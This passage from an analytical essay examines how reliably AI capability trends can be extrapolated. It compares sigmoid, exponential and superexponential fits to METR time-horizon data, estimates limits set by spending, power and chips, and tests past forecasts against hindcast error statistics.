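The two groups reached such different results partly because they measured error differently. METR minimises the squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. For the simple sigmoid, Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so an error of 20 minutes counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, as for a model with a three-hour horizon. The early models therefore barely affect the fit. The sigmoid's typical error is about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't fair. They fitted and scored each curve on the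 same few points, and METR never meant its curve to minimise errors in minutes.

Their second model separates base ability, which comes from larger models and better data, from reasoning ability:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a sigmoid, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from reasoning kept growth going as base models levelled off, so the two S-curves together looked like one exponential, and growth would end without another breakthrough of the same size.

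The idea is plausible, and many long-running trends in technology consist of such overlapping curves. But Ge and colleagues' theorem about them doesn't fit METR's data. The theorem multiplies several sigmoids that all start out growing exponentially, so overall growth is fastest at the beginning and slows each time one levels off, whereas METR's doubling times became shorter. To fit the data, a model with more breakthroughs would need some that begin late and grow faster than their predecessors.

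Newer models have ruled out the simple sigmoid. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview has one of at least 16 hours, three or four times the ceiling the sigmoid implied. Claude Opus 4.5 was an earlier warning sign. It came out in late November 2025, shortly after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November), the last of the 15 models on the list. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes in a January note published 18 days before the preprint, but the interval ran from under two hours to more than 20, so that estimate couldn't have ruled out the sigmoid on its own.

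The two-part model also did badly, though less so. It stays close to METR's original seven-month trend until July 2026. That trend, extended from o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025, gives about five hours for February 2026, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon, so METR's original exponential was also too low. The newer results are evidence against a plateau in 2025 or early 2026, but they can't rule out a later one. In November 2026, METR still found some capabilities improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America.

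Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a forecast of their own. The version for the ICML machine-learning conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and calls for stricter ways to evaluate AI forecasts. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers that every exponential eventually flattens, but not necessarily when someone analyses it.

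For a process nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the current trend began in 2019, the median expectation is seven more years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 22%. The same formula gives a 41% chance of at least ten more years:

7 / (7 + 10) = 0.41

AI developers buy their inputs in markets whose size is known, and those markets can't support ten more years of growth at the recent rate. Extrapolating that rate is therefore a reasonable starting point only for someone who has no other information.

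### How long spending can grow

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $220 trillion in 2036. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, and would reach only $195 trillion by then if it grew 5% annually in dollars.

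Spending would run into trouble long before 2036. In billions of dollars, it reaches 5% of world output when

725 × 1.77ⁿ = 0.05 × 120,000 × 1.05ⁿ

which gives n ≈ 4, or about 2030. The choice of 5% is arbitrary, but the world invests only about a quarter of its output in everything from housing to railways. At 5%, four companies would account for a fifth of that. Choosing 10% instead would postpone the date by only 16 months.

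If spending stays at or below 5% of world output, it can grow about 13-fold by 2036, or 30% a year on average. If price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate, each dollar will also buy 54 times as much computing power. Together, these increases would let a year's spending buy about 730 times as much computing power as it does now, whereas training compute growing fivefold a year would increase 9.8 million-fold over ten years. This comparison is rough, since not all of the $725 billion goes into AI and companies can give a larger share of their chips to training. Such a shift might add a factor of ten or so, far less than the 13,000-fold shortfall.

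AI could also raise the limit by making the world richer or by generating enough revenue to fund its own expansion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investors still provide most of the money the companies spend. Those investors could stop funding them well before spending reaches any limit set by world output.

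### Power, chips and data

Physical limits point to a similar date. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. Electric power was the tightest constraint, allowing about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, while chip production would allow about 9 × 10^29. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, it would reach the power limit in the spring of 2029. Epoch AI's projections therefore suggest that the present trend could continue for most of this decade. Ten years of growth from Grok 4 at that rate would require a run of about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, some 25,000 times the estimated power limit for 2030.

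The largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, Colossus 2, uses about 946 megawatts. If the largest site's power use doubled every year, it would reach about 970 gigawatts after a decade, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. Local opposition is already a problem at today's sizes. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count that developers cancelled at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

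The world's total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Training compute grows faster. If both rates continued for ten years, the largest training run would need a share of all AI chips 64 times as large as today's. Companies could meet some of this need by shifting computing from other work. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work. Moving all of it to final runs would increase the computing available for them about tenfold, but only once, and would end the experiments that improve the algorithms.

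Data are harder to assess because there is no agreed measure of how much useful data remains. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between filtering a model's initial training text and creating new exercises for reinforcement learning. Filtering seems to be a one-time gain, but companies can expand the creation of exercises and perhaps automate it. If much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, as some researchers believe, a data shortage would slow that progress too.

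None of this implies a slowdown next year. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no significant obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in its finding and changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the work. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this conclusion from the public report.

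### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in computing power would do to time horizons. Their model has two steps. First, the horizon depends on effective compute, so its growth rate is

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Second, better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power of their own. In the long run, the growth of algorithmic efficiency is then a fixed multiple of the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments take constant shares of the total, the two steps combine into

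growth of horizon = c × growth of total research compute

with a constant c. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Algorithmic progress slows along with compute, much as it would if efficiency gains depended on scale.

The formula requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. On a logarithmic chart, the two families' horizons rose with compute along nearly parallel lines. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after correcting for small models trained on more data than was efficient. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, because the lines flattened slightly at the top and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

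In OpenAI's own spending plans, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the formula projects that models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown.

The same rule can convert the spending limit into the factor by which the horizon grows over a decade. If compute grows 730-fold instead of 9.8 million-fold, it doubles 9.5 times instead of 23.2, or 41% as many times.

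| Doubling time of the horizon at the old pace of compute | Decade factor at the old pace | Decade factor under the spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 145,000 | 130 |
| 4 months | 1 billion | 5,000 |

A 5,000-fold increase from 12 hours would still lead to tasks of about 30 working years. AI could therefore still become much more capable despite a slowdown in inputs, even though the slowdown lowers the forecast by orders of magnitude.

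Events since 2025 have weakened the assumption that horizon and compute grow in a fixed ratio. The horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four, while METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning began as a small share of training, so companies could expand it much faster than their total budgets. If so, the old ratio may return once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, because it can then grow only as fast as the budget.

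### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude the most important way growth could speed up. They assume that experiments limit research and that extra research labour, human or artificial, can't replace experiments. If AI can instead do more of the research without a matching increase in chips, better models lead to better algorithms, which lead to better models.

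Whether this loop sustains itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose it grows as

dA/dt = rA^p

with human labour and computing power fixed. If p is below 1, each improvement makes the next one relatively harder, and the growth rate falls. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p stays above 1, growth accelerates and A becomes infinite at a finite date, with the hyperbolic curve as the case p = 2. Cunningham and colleagues call an increasing growth rate "self-sustaining acceleration". They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a much stronger claim, because p can fall back below 1 after a burst of progress.

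In industries from farming to semiconductors, p without any help from AI has been well below 1. AI adds a second route by which better algorithms raise the rate of research. Cunningham and colleagues express the resulting condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both efficiency and effort are estimated to triple each year, so the return is 1. Capability is measured in ECI points, and each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The condition then holds if one more ECI point raises effective research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

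The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or 0.087 per point on a natural-log scale. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.56.

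With a product of 0.56, each improvement leads to a further 0.56 of an improvement, which leads to another 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original improvement. Feedback of this strength could more than double the effect of growing budgets and staff, but progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it comes from a survey of staff. Research also needs computing power, so making people four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold. For both reasons, the true product is probably below 0.56.

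Other uncertainties could push it above 1. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's newsletter guessed, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, less than the estimated 9%. That 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the effect per point may have risen along the way. If productivity rose only 1.5-fold over the first ten points and reached four times its starting level over the last six, each of those six points added about 18%, more than the 15% required. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

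Bottlenecks could end such an acceleration soon after it began. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step eventually needs no compute at all, total efficiency only doubles. Some improvements also have fixed limits. Code that already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Experiments may be the most serious constraint, since good ideas are of little use without the chips to test them. Attempts to measure how well research labour can replace experimental compute have so far been inconclusive.

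The gains could also stay narrow. AI may become excellent at problems that a computer can check, including much of the work of making algorithms more efficient, without improving as quickly at tasks that require judgement. Progress in algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, but AI's effect on the wider economy, which pays for the chips, would not.

In a survey that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 8%. Both groups answered before the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic.

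### Doublings that get shorter

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds faster growth directly into its forecasts. Its model lets each doubling of the time horizon take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes q times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

d × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

months. When q is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only d / (1 − q) months. Starting from a doubling time of four months, small changes in q have enormous effects.

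| Each doubling takes | Doublings in ten years | Decade factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 14.5 | 24,000 |
| 1% longer | 26.4 | about 90 million |
| the same time | 30 | about 1 billion |
| 1% less | 35.5 | about 50 billion |
| 5% less | no limit | infinite after 6 years 8 months |
| 10% less | no limit | infinite after 3 years 4 months |

In METR's January note, Kwa objects that there is little data for setting this number. He says that changing it can move the AI Futures Project's forecast date for the first AI able to do all of a company's AI programming between 2028 and 2050.

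The past fits surprisingly well with each doubling taking 5% less time than the one before (q = 0.95). The horizon doubled about 14 times in the 84 months between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6. At that rate of shortening, the first doubling would have taken 8.2 months and the next one after Opus 4.6 would take 4.0, close to METR's older and newer doubling times. On that curve, the horizon becomes infinite in late 2032. But a single drop in the doubling time from seven months to four when reasoning models arrived fits about as well, and in that case growth is still exponential, at a higher rate.

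Supporters of the superexponential view have arguments besides the shape of the curve. One that Kwa considers good is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up at some point. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, makes a related case for comparing AI with people's success rates, which may also fall as tasks get longer. An AI could then match people on tasks of every length while still failing at many long ones. The post predicts that a horizon defined this way will grow hyperbolically, even if METR's measure stays exponential.

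An infinite horizon at a fixed success rate is implausible for any system that sometimes fails permanently. A project made of ten independent million-hour tasks offers ten times as many chances to fail as one of them, so beyond some length the system should succeed less than half the time. Defining the horizon relative to human success rates avoids this problem, but nobody can measure those rates on tasks that take decades.

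METR's data provide little evidence about when the time horizon would become infinite. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted a curve that reaches infinity, but the estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start. An earlier post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, claimed a good fit, but its author later acknowledged a "big error" found by another forum member. After the correction, the hyperbolic curve fitted worse than an exponential.

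Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares OpenAI's records of real research work with forecasts of this kind. From June to October 2026, the 80% horizon in those records grew much more slowly than the original *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

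## How wrong ten-year extrapolations have been

Forecasters can test a method without waiting ten years by hiding the part of an old series after a chosen date, forecasting it and comparing the forecast with the actual data. Farmer and Lafond made thousands of these hindcasts for the costs of ordinary technologies and derived a formula for the size of the errors. AI has a much shorter record, but some of the best-known extrapolations of AI progress are now old enough to check.

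### Where the error comes from

The simplest way to extrapolate is to fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat each point's distance from the line as a passing disturbance. A bad year then has no effect on the next one, because the series goes back to the line. Farmer and Lafond assume that disturbances last. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

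where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If a factory fire raises the price by 10% one year, the model expects all later prices to be 10% higher than they would otherwise have been.

A forecaster with m past yearly changes estimates the slope by averaging them. The values in between cancel, so only the first and last costs matter:

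μ̂ = (y(t) − y(t − m)) / m

The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τμ̂. Subtracting it from the true value gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t + 1) + … + n(t + τ)

The term τ(μ − μ̂) comes from misjudging the slope. Since μ̂ averages m shocks, its variance is K²/m, and repeating the same mistake for τ years multiplies that variance by τ². The remaining terms are the future shocks, which nobody could have foreseen. There are τ of them, each with variance K². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

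variance of the error = K²τ²/m + K²τ = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Most of the forecast error comes from future shocks, unless the forecast covers a longer period than the historical record, in which case most of it comes from misjudging the slope.

Many AI series cover only about six years. Suppose one has a K of 0.5, so that a typical year ends up about 1.6 times above or below the trend. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 100/6 = 26.7, and the standard deviation is 0.5 × √26.7 = 2.58 on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of e^2.58, or about 13. If the forecast is 1,000-fold growth, actual growth has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 76-fold and 13,000-fold.

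Error in estimating the slope accounts for over 60% of that variance. More history would reduce that error, but even someone who knew the slope exactly would typically be off by a factor of 5 because of future shocks.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate K from the same six changes, which widens the 95% range to about 760-fold in each direction, compared with about 160-fold if K were known.

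### Six thousand hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost series and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. Most are chemicals, and the rest include transistors, solar panels, beer and milk. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the slope from the latest six years of costs and forecast every later year in the data, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the recent noise in that technology's costs so that they could pool errors from volatile products such as memory chips with those from steady ones such as milk.

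The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The probable reason is that good and bad years come in runs. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the following year:

n(t) = v(t) + θv(t − 1)

Here the v are independent shocks and θ is the share of each that carries over. With θ = 0.63, a value chosen to fit the observed errors, the predicted errors match them at nearly every horizon from one year to twenty. Estimating θ from the cost series gave an average of about 0.25, and the errors implied by that value were too small. The model therefore does predict how errors grow with time, but its match to their overall size is partly the result of fitting.

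In the example with six years of data, a θ of 0.63 raises the typical ten-year error from a factor of 13 to about 30.

Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the most for which there was enough data. Some technologies changed pace abruptly, but not often or strongly enough to make their older data useless. If AI behaves like these technologies, this is evidence against estimating its growth from only the last year or two.

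Fast-improving technologies were also the noisiest. On average,

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

with the rate on a natural-log scale. The table applies the simple formula, without carry-over, to five of the technologies. It assumes six years of past changes and a ten-year forecast.

| Technology | Yearly rate | K | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | factor of 2.2 |
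| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | factor of 7 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 150-fold | factor of 3.5 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 330-fold | factor of 5 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | factor of 73 |

These are useful forecasts. Someone who expects transistors to become 150 times cheaper and is wrong by a factor of 3.5 in the bad direction still sees a 43-fold fall. The solar forecast has the smallest error, but that error is nearly as large as the expected fall, so six years of data could hardly establish that prices would drop at all. (With 33 years of data and the allowance for carry-over, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.)

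Training compute grows fivefold a year, a rate of 1.6 on this scale. If the relation between speed and noise still held at that rate, K would be about 1.2 and the typical ten-year error would be a factor of about 600. This estimate is a rough guess, because the fastest technology in the data improved at only about half that rate.

### Why AI may behave differently

The hindcasts used the cost of a fairly stable unit, such as a kilogram of a chemical. Measures of AI capability are less stable. METR has revised its tasks, for example, and the effects of such a revision can be mistaken for a change in the models.

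Some of the scatter in AI data is also measurement error, which does not accumulate the way lasting shocks do. If METR overestimates one model's time horizon, the mistake doesn't affect its estimate for the next model. But a forecast that starts from the latest point includes any error in that point, so a fitted line may be a better starting point when single measurements are poor.

The formula also assumes that the average rate μ never changes. METR's estimates of the doubling time have already fallen from about seven months to about four, and limits on spending could lengthen it again within ten years. The formula therefore probably underestimates the errors for AI.

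A chart of record-setting AI models can also never go down, because a bad year produces no new record. A technology's costs, by contrast, rise in bad years, and Farmer and Lafond's model uses those years to estimate how noisy the technology is.

### Forecasting from production

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law on their 51 products using the amounts manufacturers later produced, which a real forecaster would not know. Even so, its errors were only slightly smaller than those of a plain time trend. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

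The formula for the errors explains why:

variance of the error = σ²(τ + G²/S)

Here σ is the yearly noise, G is the total future growth of cumulative production on a logarithmic scale, and S is the sum of the squares of its past yearly growth rates. If production keeps growing at a constant rate, G²/S equals τ²/m and the formula is the same as for a time trend. If production grows half as fast as before, the variance from error in the estimated slope falls to a quarter.

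Forecasts of AI's capabilities from compute growth, like that of Whitfill and colleagues, lack this advantage too, because someone has to predict compute first.

Amounts can be much harder to extrapolate than costs. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy could meet 20% of energy consumption by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate. They gave no error estimate and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use, so the extrapolation will miss by a wide margin. But they compared it with an optimistic expert scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels generated 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar's share of electricity has been doubling roughly every three years, so it could pass 16% before 2030.

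### OpenAI's compute trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. The original wording, which the research project AI Impacts quotes, gave 3.5 months and noted that doubling every 18 months, the rate it gave for Moore's law, would have produced only 12-fold growth.

The starting point, the training compute of AlexNet (2012), was reliable. OpenAI estimated it once by counting the operations in the network and again by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming that the chips reached a third of their top speed. The two results differed by about 7%.

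A doubling every 3.4 months compounds to about 42-billion-fold growth over ten years. At that rate, the largest training run would have grown from AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to 2 × 10^28 FLOP by the autumn of 2022. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists no larger run up to that point. The table compares growth over the nine and a half years between AlexNet and PaLM.

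| Basis | Growth from AlexNet to April 2022 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 81-fold |
| Actual growth, AlexNet to PaLM | 5.3 million-fold |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 6.5 billion-fold |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 12.7 billion-fold |

OpenAI's trend was too high by a factor of about 2,400. Going back to the older trend, Moore's law, would have produced an even larger error, because it was too low by a factor of about 65,000.

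The fast growth did happen, but it ended early. In Epoch AI's data, compute grew 14,000-fold in the four years from AlexNet to Google's translation system GNMT in September 2016, doubling every 3.5 months. From GNMT to PaLM, it grew only 380-fold in five and a half years, doubling every 7.7 months.

OpenAI and Epoch AI disagree widely about how much compute DeepMind used in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the end of OpenAI's trend. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, while Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10^20, less than a two-hundredth as much. If OpenAI's figure is right, the slowdown was even sharper, because PaLM used only about 18 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

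OpenAI had given the main reason to expect a slowdown, which was that most of the growth came from using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Researchers trained on one to eight graphics chips in 2012–2014 and later on hundreds or more. The largest runs in 2018 used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. If chips gave 50% more computing per dollar each year, increasing compute 11.5-fold each year would take 7.7 times as much money each year. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in six years.

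Within two months, Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) warned that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI itself thought the trend might last "several more years" and stated that past trends could not show how long it would continue, so the ten-year extrapolation tests the growth rate rather than a prediction OpenAI made.

An estimate based on a longer record was much more accurate. In 2022, Epoch AI found that the compute used for notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which compounds to a million-fold in a decade. Its later estimate of recent growth was similar, at four- to fivefold a year.

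### METR's first published trend

When Kwa and colleagues published their 207-day doubling time in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February). Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, so the trend predicted

60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 3.2 hours

METR measured about 12 hours, almost four times the forecast. Even the lower end of its wide confidence interval, 5 hours, is above the forecast.

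The shorter record would have given a better forecast here. Kwa and colleagues also noted that a doubling time of about four months fit models from 2024 and early 2025. That rate would have predicted about seven hours for Opus 4.6, which is within METR's interval. METR's trend failed because it averaged a faster recent pace with slower earlier years, whereas OpenAI's extended a few unusually fast years. A forecaster could not have reliably determined from the data available at the time whether a fast recent pace would last.

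Farmer and Lafond's formula makes a miss by a factor of four in less than a year comparable to a miss by a factor of thousands in a decade. Their relation between speed and noise gives a K of about 0.95 for METR's trend, which makes the miss 1.3 standard deviations. For OpenAI's trend, using Epoch AI's figures and forecasting from GNMT to PaLM, K is about 1.8 and the miss is 1.1 standard deviations. Both misses are about as large as one would expect for trends this fast and records this short, although two cases are weak evidence and this applies the relation far beyond the technologies it was based on.

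METR's miss affects its longer forecast, in which the original trend reached one-month tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A month of work (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At the old rate, those doublings would take until spring 2028, slightly before the forecast range. At four months per doubling, they would take until spring 2027.

### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Ray Kurzweil made an unusually long list of predictions that others could check. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the worlds of 2009 and 2019 in detail. He later graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as entirely or essentially correct.

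Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to rate the predictions, and they were less generous. For 2009, a little over 40% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true". For 2019, about a quarter were, and more than half were "false". Part of the disagreement over 2009 is about how strictly to read the predictions. For example, Kurzweil expected people to create most text by speaking to a computer, and a lenient judge could give him credit because dictation software existed.

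His computing forecasts are easier to grade. He expected $1,000 to buy about a trillion calculations a second in 2009, and graphics cards at that price could do this. For 2019 he expected 20 million billion calculations a second from a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars, or about $6,000 in 2019 dollars. A leading consumer graphics card then cost about $1,200 and performed about 13.4 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second. Five of these cards, bought for $6,000, would perform about 67 trillion, so the forecast was about 300 times too high. Counting 16-bit operations on specialised circuits instead, it was about 40 times too high.

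Kurzweil's ten-year forecast was good and his twenty-year forecast was poor, although both came from the same book and the same trend. His 2019 figure required price-performance to grow 5,000-fold in the 2010s, much faster than it did.

### AI 2027 and the expert panels

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that by the middle of that year the best coding agents would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 75%. The AI Futures Project later graded its own scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. An update raised this estimate to about 75%.

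These grades are close for a forecast of one or two years, but the same errors would be large over a decade. An event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would arrive after 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace, or after 32 months at 75%. If the predicted pace meant million-fold growth over a decade, 65% of that pace on a logarithmic scale would mean 8,000-fold growth, and 75% would mean 32,000-fold. The grades also depend on a choice about how to combine very different measures into one percentage. The scenario does far worse in Naam's comparison with agents doing real work at Google and OpenAI.

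Panels of forecasters, by contrast, have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four tests. The best score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge. They slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the model, which AI companies worked on much less.

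The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 and asked for the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI experts said 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score. Both groups had also put low probabilities on the scores that models later reached on the MATH benchmark. But they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

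All these panels forecast only a few years ahead. A 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues is closer to a ten-year test. The respondents' median estimate for when AI could write a good high-school essay was 2026, and most teachers would probably say it could by 2023. Their estimate for driving a lorry as well as a person was 2027, which may be too early for most roads.

### Whether the errors lean one way

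These cases show no general tendency towards optimism or pessimism. OpenAI's trend, Kurzweil's 2019 forecasts and *AI 2027* were too fast, while METR's trend and the panels' benchmark forecasts were too slow. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast. The difference could easily have been chance up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that they had few technologies left to test.

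Whether a forecast runs too high or too low may depend more on what is being forecast than on the forecaster's temperament. Forecasts of inputs, such as compute or solar panels, ran too high when they extended a period of unusually fast investment. Benchmark forecasts ran too low, possibly because scores often follow an S-curve. A model that solves 7% of the problems is on the flat early part, where past gains are little help in predicting the steep rise that follows. This explanation fits the cases, but there are fewer than ten, and many concern the same few years of AI progress.

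The record is also selective, starting with the choice of the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 series because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole period. These included crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 13% a year in their data. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. For several decades, for example, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

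Randomly removing half of the 53 technologies hardly changed the results, but this test can't correct for kinds of technology missing from the data. Researchers rarely keep 20 years of cost figures for a product that failed. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data, which overlap heavily with Farmer and Lafond's, probably have "a strong sample bias". The series come from published experience curves, and many of those for chemicals come from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group.

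The famous AI forecasts are an even less representative sample. People still quote Moore's 1965 forecast because it came true, and OpenAI's compute trend drew attention because the growth was so extreme. Extreme growth rates are more likely than ordinary ones to come partly from luck or a temporary boom, so forecasts that extend them will tend to be too high. Forecasting tournaments avoid most of this selection because the organisers fix the questions in advance and count every answer, but no AI tournament has yet run for ten years.
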